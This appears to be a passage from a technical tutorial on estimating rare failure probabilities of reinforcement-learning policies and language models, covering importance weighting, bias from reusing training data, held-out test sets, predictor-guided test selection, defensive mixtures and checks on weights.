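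The comparison can still help in choosing a checkpoint. Suppose 25 of the checkpoints have a risk of 0.0001 and the other 25 have a risk of 0.0003. About nine of the safer checkpoints and one of the riskier ones will show no failures. Picking at random from those ten gives an average risk of about 0.00012, compared with 0.0002 for a random pick from all 50. The reported risk of zero is still too low. Running new episodes of the checkpoint after choosing it would give an unbiased estimate.

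The same applies to choosing among random seeds, network sizes or stopping times.

### Why learners can reuse data anyway

Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient from trajectories, update the policy and repeat. Many of them reweight old trajectories to the current policy, so their gradients also have target bias. Lin and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed these estimates were unbiased. For example, Zheng and Xie (2022), in *Green Simulation Based Policy Optimization with Partial Historical Trajectory Reuse*, prove unbiasedness as if the policies were fixed. They recognise that data from successive iterations are dependent, and try to reduce the dependence by drawing stored samples at random.

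Sampling the log at random cannot remove the bias. In the ten-action example, every failure in the log has weight zero, no matter how the engineer samples it. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) state in *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* that sampling with replacement does not remove the dependence, and they bound the bias instead.

The method reuses an old policy's data only if the reweighted gradient from those data has at most c times the variance of a gradient from fresh data. The experiments approximate this test with a rule that needs less computation, based on the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The weights use the probability ratio for a single action, so they don't correct for differences in which states the policies visit. The bias therefore comes partly from those differences and partly from the current policy's dependence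 on the data it was trained on.

If the step size at update k is proportional to k^(−r), with r between 0 and 1, and the buffer holds data from the last B policies, one main term of the bound is proportional to

B / (k − B)^r.

For r = 0.5 and B = 400, this term falls about tenfold between update 10,000 and update 1,000,000, because later steps are smaller and the policies in the buffer are therefore closer together. A larger buffer reduces the variance but raises the bound on the bias. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) concludes that a learner should discard data from policies that are too old.

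How old a past policy's data can be and still help depends on the algorithm. Zheng and colleagues added their method to three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and A2C, and tested them on four simulated control tasks with five random seeds. Average final reward rose in all twelve combinations of algorithm and task, by between 1% and 364%. When they increased the buffer to 1,000 or more past policies, PPO learned noticeably more slowly, TRPO changed little, and A2C did best.

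Theory also supports reusing old data. Lin and colleagues prove that the bias from reuse becomes negligible as training continues, and that their learner converges faster than one that uses only new data. Montenegro and colleagues count the trajectories needed to bring the squared length of the gradient below ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner needs 1/ε² trajectories without reuse and 1/ε if it reuses all past trajectories. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 compared with 100.

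None of these results makes the same data suitable for estimating risk. A gradient only has to point in a useful direction, and the learner can correct a poor step with later data. In the ten-action example, dropping the actions that failed was a good update, but if someone uses the resulting risk estimate of zero to approve the policy, no later step corrects it.

The guarantees also concern absolute error. An error of 0.001 may be harmless in a gradient, but in an estimate of a 0.0001 crash risk it is ten times the risk itself. Zheng and colleagues describe the bias as difficult to estimate in practice, so an engineer cannot simply subtract it.

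### Keeping a held-out stream

An engineer can collect a real version of the second log that Ying and colleagues imagined in their proof. The system randomly assigns each episode to training or testing before it starts. The current policy runs both kinds of episode, but the learner never receives the test episodes.

Conditional on the training episodes, the final policy and all the logging policies are fixed. The test episodes are independent of one another and did not influence the final policy, so their weighted failure rate is an unbiased estimate of that policy's failure probability. Pooled weights also give an unbiased estimate, because the outcomes of test episodes cannot change the policies in the weights' denominator.

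Test data must stay completely separate from training. A test failure must not enter the replay buffer, change the scale of the rewards or cause anyone to stop training early. If engineers revise the car's software because of a crash during a test episode, the later policies depend on the test data.

Holding out test episodes leaves less data for training and makes the estimate less precise. If the system holds out 200 of the 1,000 episodes in the ten-action example, the learner trains on 800 and its expected risk rises slightly, from 0.000905 to 0.000923. The held-out estimate is correct on average, but its relative error is about 230%, and the test episodes contain no failure in 83% of repetitions.

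A constant estimate of zero has a relative error of 100%, which is lower than the unbiased estimate's. But another 100,000 test episodes would reduce the unbiased estimate's error to about 10%, while the estimate from the training data would still be zero.

The same number of held-out episodes gives a more precise estimate when the old policies failed more often than the new one. In the overtaking example, holding out half of the 10,000 old episodes leaves about 50 crashes for testing. The relative error for the new policy is then about 14%, compared with 10% if all the episodes were used for testing. The learner also has only half as many crashes to learn from.

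### Splitting a log afterwards

If nobody set up a held-out stream, the engineer can split an existing log into halves, train a policy on each half and test it on the other. Every episode is then used for both training and testing, but the engineer has to train twice.

With a fixed logging policy, each estimate is unbiased for the policy being tested, but neither policy was trained on the whole log. In the ten-action example, a policy trained on 500 episodes has an expected risk of about 0.00095, so the average of the two estimates is about 5% too high for the policy trained on all 1,000. Ten-fold cross-validation would reduce this difference, because each policy would be trained on nine tenths of the log, but it would require ten training runs.

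Splitting the log into training and test episodes does not work in general if the learner was adapting while it collected them. Suppose the engineer trains a new policy on the odd-numbered episodes and tests it on the even-numbered ones. A crash in episode 40 may have changed how the learner drove in episode 41 and every later episode. The odd-numbered episodes therefore carry information about the test data, and so does any policy trained on them.

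### Scoring each policy on later data

An engineer can still get valid tests from an adapting learner's log if she saves a checkpoint after episode k and evaluates it by reweighting only later episodes. The history up to episode k determines the checkpoint, so the target is fixed before any test episode begins. The proof for plain weights then applies, even though the later logging policies keep adapting. The learner can also train on the test episodes, so no data are lost.

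Evaluating a checkpoint on later data always gives the risk of an earlier policy, because the current policy has no later data yet. The estimate also becomes less precise as the learner's policy moves away from the checkpoint, and the support condition can fail. Suppose the learner in the ten-action example saves a checkpoint after 1,000 episodes, then continues for another 1,000 and drops each action as soon as it fails. The learner cannot repeat a failure after dropping the action, but the checkpoint still could, so the estimate for the checkpoint is about 5% too low on average. If the learner instead reduced each failed action's probability to 0.001, the estimate would be unbiased, but a repeated failure would have a weight of 100.

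### Bounds for every policy at once

An engineer who has no separate test data can use an error bound that holds for every policy the learner might have chosen. It then holds for the one it did choose, however it used the data. Ying and colleagues give such a bound for a finite set of N policies, using n independent trajectories from one logging policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

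w_max · √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of the true value, where w_max is the largest possible importance weight.

The same argument applies to the 50 checkpoints, each tested on its own 10,000 episodes. With w_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0195, nearly 200 times the true risk. It would still be about 0.0136 for one checkpoint chosen in advance, so the bound is wide mainly because it doesn't account for how rare the failures are.

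A limit calculated from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of failures, is much tighter. If a checkpoint named in advance has no failures in 10,000 episodes, its risk is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. To cover all 50 checkpoints at once, the engineer divides the allowed 5% chance of error among them, which raises the limit to about 0.0007. She can then choose any checkpoint with no failures and report the higher limit.

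This works for 50 policies but not for the full set of policies a learner could produce. In the ten-action example, the learner could keep any non-empty set of actions in each situation, which gives 1,023¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies. With 1,000 episodes, the bound of Ying and colleagues is then at least 1.86, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

When the policy has continuous parameters, there are infinitely many possible policies. Montenegro and colleagues therefore use a covering argument to control the bias that data reuse introduces into their gradients. They bound the error at a finite grid of parameter values, then use the smoothness of the estimate to extend the bound to the values in between. The uniform bound of Madhow and colleagues for pooled transitions is also too wide for rare failures.

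The set of candidates can also be small by design. Biswas and Zhu fix a finite list of target policies before collecting any data, and their large-sample guarantee covers all the estimates together. An engineer who reports only the lowest estimate still has to account for having selected it.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set stays independent of the policy only while its results don't influence training. Suppose an engineer keeps 10,000 simulated traffic scenarios for testing. She changes the car's policy, tests the new version on the scenarios, and keeps the change if the number of crashes falls. Suppose also that her changes don't affect the overall risk, which is 0.0001 for every version, but that each version crashes in a different set of rare situations, so the versions' scores are independent of each other.

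| Versions tried | Average of the lowest estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.000048 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

After ten versions, the estimate is about a hundred times too low, even though the learner never trained on the test scenarios. Test sets for rare failures become unreliable especially quickly with reuse because the estimate depends on one or two crashes, and a version that happens to avoid them gets an estimate of zero.

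If the engineer looks at the individual crashes and fixes each one, the set can become useless as a test after a single round. This is the same problem as in the ten-action example, with the engineer in the learner's place. Replaying old training failures as a test has this defect from the start, because the learner has already trained on them.

A test set stays reliable for longer if the developer learns less from each test. Suppose she is told only whether each new version passed, meaning that it had no crashes in the 10,000 scenarios, and nothing else about the test affects her work. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions depending on the first result, four possible third versions, and so on. Ten rounds therefore allow at most 1,023 possible versions. A binomial upper limit on the crash probability that covers all of them is about 0.001 for a version that passes,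 compared with 0.0003 for a single version named in advance. If she saw the full list of crashes each time, there would be far too many possible versions for such a limit to be useful.

She can also replace the scenarios after each round or keep a final set that nobody opens until the policy is frozen. If she keeps a final set, she can use the other scenarios freely during development, but she can use the final set only once for an unbiased estimate. If a disappointing result leads her to change the policy, the next version needs new test data.

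## Using old failures to choose tests and fresh runs to measure

A test set that nobody opens until the policy is frozen gives an unbiased estimate. But if the policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, a set of 10,000 ordinary episodes will contain only about one failure. Old failures can make such a test more productive. They can't measure the risk of a policy that trained on them, but they do indicate which situations are dangerous. Engineers can then test the frozen policy mostly in those situations and correct for having chosen them. The procedure has four steps:

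1. Train a predictor on old episodes. For each starting condition x, such as the weather and the shape of the road, it outputs a predicted failure probability f(x).
2. Freeze the policy and the predictor.
3. Draw starting conditions from a proposal distribution that favours those with a high f(x).
4. Run the policy once from each of them, and weight each failure by w(x) = ρ(x)/q(x). Here ρ(x) is the ordinary probability of the starting condition, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal.

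The estimate is the average of w(x)Y over the test episodes, where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let f\*(x) be the frozen policy's true failure probability from x. The mean of one term is

Σ q(x) · [ρ(x)/q(x)] · f\*(x) = Σ ρ(x) · f\*(x) = p.

The predictor drops out of the mean, so its errors affect only the variance of the estimate. This holds even though the policy and the predictor learned from the same old failures, because the test episodes are run afterwards. The target policy acts in every test, so the weight contains no action probabilities and, unlike the weight of an old trajectory, does not grow with the length of the episode.

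The support condition still applies: q(x) must be above zero wherever the policy could fail.

### Why the square root

Suppose 1% of the new car's episodes start in fog, where it crashes with probability 0.01. The rest start in clear weather, where it crashes with probability 0.000001. The total risk is about 0.000101, and nearly all of it comes from fog.

It seems natural to choose each starting condition in proportion to its contribution to the risk, ρ(x)f\*(x). But that gains nothing. The mean square of one term is

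Σ ρ(x)² · f\*(x) / q(x),

and with q(x) = ρ(x)f\*(x)/p, this sum equals p, exactly as in plain counting. In the example, 99% of the tests would start in fog. A crash in clear weather would be very rare but would have a weight of about 101, and such crashes would cause nearly all of the variance.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to ρ(x)√f\*(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum above is at least the square of Σ ρ(x)√f\*(x), and this proposal attains that minimum. The table compares the effects of different proposals in the fog example.

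| Proposal | Tests in fog | Average estimate | Episodes for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | 1% | 0.000101 | 990,000 |
| Proportional to true risk | 99% | 0.000101 | 990,000 |
| Square root of true risk | 50% | 0.000101 | 38,700 |
| Square root, with fog risk predicted 100 times too low | 9% | 0.000101 | 117,000 |
| Square root, with fog risk predicted as zero | 0% | 0.000001 | Impossible |

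A serious error in the predictor triples the number of runs needed, but the estimate is still correct on average unless the predictor outputs exactly zero. A predictor that is wrong by the same factor everywhere does no harm, because the factor cancels when the proposal is normalised.

The square root is best when chance still affects the outcome after the tester has set the starting condition. If each starting condition either always or never leads to failure, f\* is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the ideal proposal draws only starting conditions that lead to failure.

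### The algorithm

Uesato and colleagues draw from this proposal by rejection:

1. Draw a starting condition x in the ordinary way and accept it with probability √f(x). Repeat until one is accepted.
2. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total S.
3. After T runs, draw a much larger separate sample of ordinary starting conditions and average √f(x) over it. Call this average Z.
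4. Report Z · S/T.

Only step 2 runs the agent; the other steps evaluate the predictor, which takes little compute. With a perfect predictor in the fog example, the program would draw about 500 starting conditions for each one it accepted.

The average Z replaces the unknown constant in the weights. The estimate remains unbiased because Z comes from a separate sample and multiplies the total instead of dividing it. The algorithm also works with powers other than one half. Uesato and colleagues suggest a larger power if the predictor tends to overestimate risk and a smaller one if it tends to underestimate.

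### Predictors trained on weaker agents

A final agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes produces too few failures to train a predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore used episodes from earlier in the same training run, when the agent failed more often. For each episode, the predictor received the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions. It learned to predict whether the episode failed.

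Using old failures to choose tests relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. Suppose the true risk is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples per episode of what makes a starting condition difficult. The predictor may badly misjudge the final agent's overall weakness, but this error scales the predicted risk of every starting condition equally, so it cancels when tests are chosen.

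In the driving task, the starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the humanoid task, the starting condition was a standing pose drawn from about 60 million, and any fall was a failure. The team left out the earliest part of training and used the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes.

For the humanoid, the predictor compared each pose with the 32 most similar poses in the data. When even those were very different from the pose, it predicted a higher risk, so unfamiliar poses were less likely to be left out of the tests.

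The table compares ordinary testing with the use of the predictor. The first two rows are medians over five agents.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, ordinary tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the risk, ordinary tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the risk, weighted tests | 750 | 15,000 |

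The last two rows give the number of episodes after which 95% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true risk. That number fell 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. The number of episodes needed to find a single failure fell about 200-fold and 3,100-fold. Estimation gains less because it has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportions, while a search can stop at the first failure.

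This design meets both requirements for an unbiased estimate. The agent was frozen during the evaluation, and the runs that measured its risk were new. The old failures influenced only where those runs started.

### Why replaying old failures is not enough

A simpler method is to rerun the frozen agent from every starting condition that led to a failure in training. Uesato and colleagues tried this, beginning with the most recent failures from the least noisy versions of the agent. For the median humanoid agent, this method took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for ordinary tests. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all the starting poses that had made it fail in training, so replaying them found no failures, even though it still failed in ordinary tests.

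In the driving task, the agent had trained on sharper turns than the test included, so fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test. None of them caused another crash when replayed. A replay without crashes is therefore weak evidence of safety. It can't provide a failure probability either, because sampling only from old failures gives every other starting condition a probability of zero, which violates the support condition. A predictor generalises from the old failures to untried starting conditions.

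The predictor also helped choose between versions of an agent. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 humanoid checkpoints, so it could not rank those 36. Weighted tests quickly identified the weaker versions, and the version they selected was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by ordinary tests. As with any choice among checkpoints, the selected version needs to be tested on new episodes before anyone reports its risk.

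### Defensive mixtures

If a predictor underestimates the risk of a dangerous situation, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but most individual estimates are too low. This is because the situation seldom appears in the tests, and a failure there gets a very large weight. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary and weighted tests side by side. The engineer reports the failure rate from the ordinary tests if they find several failures, and reports the weighted estimate otherwise. This never takes more than about twice as much testing as ordinary tests alone.

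Choosing the estimate after seeing the results biases the reported risk. Suppose the engineer expects one failure in the ordinary tests. She uses the failure rate from those tests if there are three or more failures, and the other estimate if there are fewer. Because she uses the ordinary rate only when it is unusually high, the risk she reports is about 18% too high on average. Fixing the weight of each estimate in advance would avoid this.

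A defensive mixture builds the protection into the proposal. Let q₁ be the proposal based on the predictor. The engineer instead draws from

q(x) = (1 − ε) · q₁(x) + ε · ρ(x),

where ε is a small share of ordinary tests. The proposal now includes every starting condition that can occur, so the support condition holds whatever the predictor outputs. No weight can exceed 1/ε, because q(x) is at least ερ(x). The mean square of a term is therefore at most p/ε, which is 1/ε times its value in plain counting. It is also at most 1/(1 − ε) times its value under q₁ alone. With ε = 0.1, the protection costs at most about 11% more episodes if the predictor is good. If the predictor is useless, the test needs about ten times as many episodes as plain counting at worst.

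That worst case can occur. Suppose the predictor again gives fog a risk of zero and ε is 0.1. The mixture removes the bias, so the estimate averages the true value of 0.000101, but only one test in 1,000 starts in fog. In 10,000 tests, the engineer expects 0.1 crashes there, so about 90% of the time she sees none and reports far too low a risk. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take nearly ten million tests.

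If the tester also chooses what happens during the episode, the mixture should apply to whole episodes. The program runs a share ε of the episodes entirely under ordinary conditions and divides by the mixture's probability of the whole sequence. The weight for the whole episode is then at most 1/ε. If the program mixes separately at each step, that limit applies only to each step's factor, and the product over many steps can be very large.

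### Proposals that change during the evaluation

We can also use test results to adjust the proposal, and the survey by Corso and colleagues covers two ways to do this. One, the cross-entropy method, runs a batch of tests, keeps those that came closest to failure, and refits the proposal to make similar tests more likely. It repeats this with a stricter standard each time until failures are common.

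The other approach chooses what happens at each step according to the danger it creates. Let u be the next disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and let s′ be the state it leads to. If V(s) is the probability of failure from state s, the ideal proposal is

q(u | s) = P(u | s) · V(s′) / V(s).

The weight for that step is V(s)/V(s′). When the step weights are multiplied over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving V at the start divided by V at the end. Under this proposal every run ends in failure, where V is 1, so for a fixed starting state every run has weight V(s₀) = p, and a single run gives p exactly. There is no square root here because the tester controls all the randomness.

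This proposal can't be used directly because it requires V, and anyone who knew V would already know p. But an approximation of V can still produce a good proposal. Accelerated Policy Evaluation (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) treats the environment as an adversary and adjusts its proposal toward the ideal one as it tests. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2025) fit a state-dependent proposal to a relaxed version of the ideal one.

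Such methods can keep their estimates unbiased for the same reason that plain trajectory weights remain unbiased when the logging policy changes. Each batch's proposal may depend only on earlier batches, and the engineer must fix the number of batches in advance. The tested policy must also stay the same, because if engineers retrain it between batches, each batch measures a different risk.

The guarantee also fails if the program stops once the estimate looks stable, or if it recalculates the weights of old runs using a proposal fitted to those runs. If the program reports the learned value of V at the start instead of a weighted failure rate, the estimate again has all the errors of a safety critic.

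A more common problem is a proposal that fits the first few failures too closely. Suppose 10,000 of a million equally likely scenarios always end in a crash, so the risk is 0.01. The first 1,000 tests find ten crashes, and the program refits the proposal to draw only those ten scenarios. Every later test then crashes with a weight of 0.00001, so the program reports a risk of 0.00001, a thousand times too low, with no apparent error. Keeping 10% of the tests ordinary would make the estimate unbiased again, because the other crashes could then be drawn, each with a weight of 10.

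The cross-entropy method also needs a way to rank tests that did not fail. Uesato and colleagues did not use it because their only signal was whether the agent failed. Almost every test in a batch would have looked equally safe, so fitting a good proposal to the final humanoid agent would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes.

### A robot policy that retrains on its failures

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of labour to a policy that changes in rounds. The rarest failures in the paper involve a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, walking over bumps and hollows. In each round, a predictor learns from the outcomes of running the current policy, then selects riskier terrain for collecting more training data. A second policy, the specialist, trains on those data. The complete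 system uses the specialist when predicted risk is above a threshold and the frozen original policy otherwise.

The predictor's training data are far from representative because the team labelled only the last four steps before each failure as dangerous and kept about one in 100 of the safe steps. Its outputs can therefore be used to rank risk, but not as probabilities. This is not a serious flaw, because the team measures the failure rate by weighting the failures in new runs rather than reading it from the predictor.

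The researchers fix both policies, the predictor and the threshold before each evaluation. At each step, the tester picks one of 10,000 pieces of terrain. If any piece has a predicted risk above 0.3, the tester picks in proportion to predicted risk 99% of the time and uniformly at random the other 1%. Otherwise, it picks uniformly. The program records the probability it actually used at each step and multiplies the ratios of original to actual probability to get a running weight. Under a second rule, the tester returns to uniform choices if this weight becomes too small. Neither rule biases the estimate, because each depends only on what has already happened.

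The table shows the estimated failure rates, each from about 120,000 weighted episodes.

| Version | Failure rate per episode |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.000358 |
| After three rounds | 0.000248 |
| After six rounds, threshold 0.8 | 0.000243 |
| After six rounds, threshold 0.5 | 0.000147 |

In the same number of ordinary episodes, the original policy would have failed about 43 times and the final version about 18 times. With the chosen terrain, the original policy failed in at least 681 episodes. Because the weights are unequal, these 681 failures are less informative than 681 ordinary ones, but they cover many more dangerous situations than 43 failures could.

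The team froze each version during its evaluation and did not train on the evaluation episodes. They chose the final threshold of 0.5 on separate validation runs. They report the last round instead of the best one, to avoid picking a round because its test result was low. For the comparison policy, which trained on randomly chosen terrain, they report the lowest rate of three rounds, 0.000357, and acknowledge that such minima may be optimistic.

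One weakness is that the same predictor selects the training terrain, decides when the specialist takes over, and selects the test terrain. If it misses a kind of danger, the specialist gets little practice with it, the original policy stays in control when it occurs, and the tests seldom include it. The estimate is still unbiased, but it will most likely understate the probability of failure. The 1% of choices made uniformly give limited protection because the mixing happens at every step, so the weight can have up to 30 factors, each as large as 100.

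The target is also the failure rate on terrain drawn uniformly from the grid. He et al. point out that such a set of candidates may not match the conditions of real use.

They also tested a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. The weighted failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, but this result was based on only 50 trials. The weights were so unequal that the trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, and the 95% interval for the final system ran from 1.3% to 6.6%. Weighted tests can reduce the number of physical trials needed, but 50 are still too few to measure a rare failure.

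### Language models with altered weights

For a language model, the rare event may come from the model's random choices of tokens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such an event for a fixed prompt. They train a copy of the model, with slightly altered network weights, to produce the event more often. They then apply the same trajectory weights as for old policies, with the altered copy as the logging policy.

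The method does not need old failures. It uses a surrogate, a quantity that rises as the event becomes more likely and that the program can raise by following its gradient. For the event that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word at each position. At each training step, the program draws 128 responses from the current copy and adjusts the copy to raise the surrogate. A penalty limits how far the copy's token probabilities can move from the original's, and the program strengthens it when the importance weights become too unequal. After 300 steps, the program freezes the copy too and computes the estimate from a new set of responses.

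To check the results, the team needed events whose true probability they could calculate. They mostly used the appearance of a particular token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. At every position, the model gives that token a probability of coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives a precise reference value, even if the token never appears in the sample.

The table gives the number of responses needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. The single-token rows are averages over ten events.

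| Event | Probability | Plain counting | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50, GPT-2 Small | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 |
| One token in 10, Gemma-2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 135 million | 1,445 |
| Three tokens in a set order, GPT-2 Small | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 |
| Three tokens in any order, GPT-2 Small | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 |

These figures leave out the computing time spent training the copy. With training included, total computing time fell by a factor of about 950 for the first row, 35 for the third and 11 for the fourth. For an event with probability 0.0026, training took far more computing time than it saved, and plain counting took about a sixtieth of the total.

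A factor of ten is also a loose standard, and the advantage shrank as the team required more accuracy. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically off by no more than a factor of about 15 for events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷.

Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error of an estimate from N responses into two parts:

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the probability of the event under the altered copy, and D is the chi-squared divergence between the true distribution of the event's forms and the distribution the copy produces. Training raises r, but it can also raise D by making the copy concentrate on the easiest way to produce the event.

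For example, suppose the event has two equally likely forms. The altered copy produces the event half of the time, but only one in 2,000 of those events takes the second form. D is then about 500, and the relative error from 128 responses is about 280%. In 97% of repetitions the second form never appears, so the estimate is about half the true probability and the weights look stable. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights don't prove that a sample covers every form of the event. Their penalty cannot restore a form that the surrogate systematically misses.

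Other methods did worse on these events. Cross-entropy versions gave no measurable saving for the events in 50-token responses. Versions that used importance weights while fitting the proposal either failed to make the event common enough or collapsed onto a few ways of producing it. A method by Dorman and colleagues, which changes existing responses a little at a time, recorded no events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

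Angell and colleagues build their proposals from examples of the harmful output, which is closer to using old failures. Yang and colleagues report that this method cut the number of samples 10- to 20-fold for events with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. For rarer events, finding the examples is itself a rare-event problem. If an earlier checkpoint of the same model produced the harmful output more often, it could perhaps supply the examples, as the weaker humanoid agents did.

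The original model stayed frozen throughout, and the final responses were new, so the estimates are unbiased as long as the copy can produce every form of the event. The tests used small models and do not show how well the method would work on a destructive sequence of actions by a software agent. Such an event would need its own surrogate.

### Estimates from a model's activations

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study a different source of chance, random inputs. The model always outputs its most likely next token, and the rare event is that this token is a particular one. They use three small models, with one, two and four layers, and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

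Sampling text inputs from a proposal distribution would be the direct counterpart of choosing a car's starting conditions. The resulting estimates can be unbiased, but for the rarest tokens the two existing methods often found no input that produced the event, so they returned zero. Text also has no obvious intermediate steps between an input that fails and one that doesn't.

Parulekar and Liu therefore work with activations, the numbers the network computes from its input just before it outputs a token. They fit a heavy-tailed probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then apply adaptive splitting to that distribution, scoring each activation by how close the chosen token comes to being the most likely one.

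Here the model is frozen, but the measurements come from the fitted distribution rather than fresh inputs, so an error in the fit biases the estimate. If the fitted distribution gives the failing region half its true probability, the estimate will be about half the true risk, however many activations the program draws. Some of these activations may not correspond to any possible text. The splitting step moves activations by small random changes, and making too few of them adds further bias. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe the method as unbiased only under the fitted distribution and with exact sampling, and do not offer it as a safety certificate.

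An older method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if the two parts were independent. It never returned zero, but it overestimated the risk, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

When the comparison penalised over- and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than the older one for the one- and four-layer models and about as well for the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because its estimates tended to be too high.

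Even the reference values were uncertain for the rarest events. They came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times on average, giving a relative error of 48%.

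## Checking an estimate and stating its uncertainty

The language-model studies could compare their estimates with reference values, however uncertain. An engineer testing a real system seldom has a reference value, so she has to judge even an estimate she knows is unbiased from its own data and a few extra runs.

### The new manoeuvre

Suppose training has taught the car a new manoeuvre, such as merging into a small gap. The new policy uses it in half of its episodes, the manoeuvre ends in a crash with probability 0.0002, and nothing else causes a crash. The new policy's risk of a crash is therefore 0.0001 per episode. The old policy used the manoeuvre in 0.1% of its episodes, so each crash recorded under the old policy has weight 0.5/0.001 = 500.

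A log of 10,000 old episodes contains, on average, about 10 manoeuvres and 0.002 crashes. About 99.8% of such logs contain no crash and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others contain exactly one crash and give an estimate of 500/10,000 = 0.05, which is 500 times too high. The mean of these estimates is 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, the true risk, but no single estimate is close to it. A relative error of 10% would take 500 million old episodes by the earlier variance formula, compared with a million new ones.

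When the log contains no crash, the usual standard error is zero too, as in the ten-action example, so it gives no warning.

### Apparent bias in splitting

Researchers who work on splitting call this effect apparent bias. Bréhier and colleagues saw it when they used each of three importance functions to simulate a particle crossing between two valleys. All three give unbiased estimates, but with too few repetitions the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, as if some of the programs were faulty.

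The intervals were too narrow because they used the measured variance, which stayed far below the true variance until one of the few repetitions with an enormous estimate occurred. The average and the interval then both jumped. Rarer crossings needed more repetitions before the intervals overlapped, and at the lowest temperature mentioned, six million repetitions were not enough.

The table shows how much of the average came from the 100 largest of six million estimates, at a somewhat higher temperature. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

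| Importance function | Average of all estimates | Average without the 100 largest | Share owed to the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting valley | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10% |
| Distance from the destination | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 90% |
| Horizontal position | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 77% |

Someone who ran 10,000 repetitions with the second function would have an 85% chance of getting none of those 100. The reported probability would then typically be about a tenth of the overall average.

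A perfect importance function reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bréhier and colleagues note that even then, for very small probabilities, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability is approximately log-normal, so its median is below its mean. For a risk of 0.0001, a typical repetition with 10 runs gives an estimate nearly 40% too low, while one with 400 runs gives an estimate only about 1% too low. The small repetitions recommended earlier are therefore reliable only when averaged.

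### Checks on the weights

The quickest check is to average the weights of all the logged episodes, including the safe ones. If the old policies could have taken every action the target policy takes, each weight has mean one given the past, so the average should be close to one. Suppose the log records the old policy's overtaking rate as 0.1 when it was 0.2. Every crash would then count double, and the average weight would be about 0.89. With 10,000 episodes, chance alone would move the average by only about 0.005. If the old policy had never used the new manoeuvre, the average would be 0.5.

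The weights of very long episodes usually fail this check too. With the small policy difference used earlier, a 1,000-step episode typically has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, and the average weight over any realistic log is far below one.

The new-manoeuvre log passes this check, since with about ten manoeuvres in it the average weight usually lies between 0.84 and 1.16. The check measures how often the target's actions appear in the log. It does not show whether there were enough of them to produce a crash. It can also miss rare behaviour, because leaving out something the target does in 1% of episodes lowers the average only from 1 to 0.99. A low average does not always mean an error. If the old policy always overtook, every weight in the original overtaking example would be 0.002, but the plain estimate would still be correct on average.

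The next quantity to compute is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. For a risk estimate, it should count failures only:

(w₁Y₁ + … + wₙYₙ)² / (w₁²Y₁ + … + wₙ²Yₙ).

If all the failures have the same weight, the effective number of failures is the actual number. When failures are rare, the relative error measured from the log is about one over the square root of the effective number. In the overtaking example, the effective number is 100, so the relative error is about 10%. Applying the same formula to all episodes would give about 8,000, which almost entirely reflects the safe episodes. In the new-manoeuvre log, the effective number of failures is nearly always zero.

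In splitting, it helps to count how many of the original runs have descendants among the final ones. Bréhier and colleagues show a case where all 20 final runs descended from just two.

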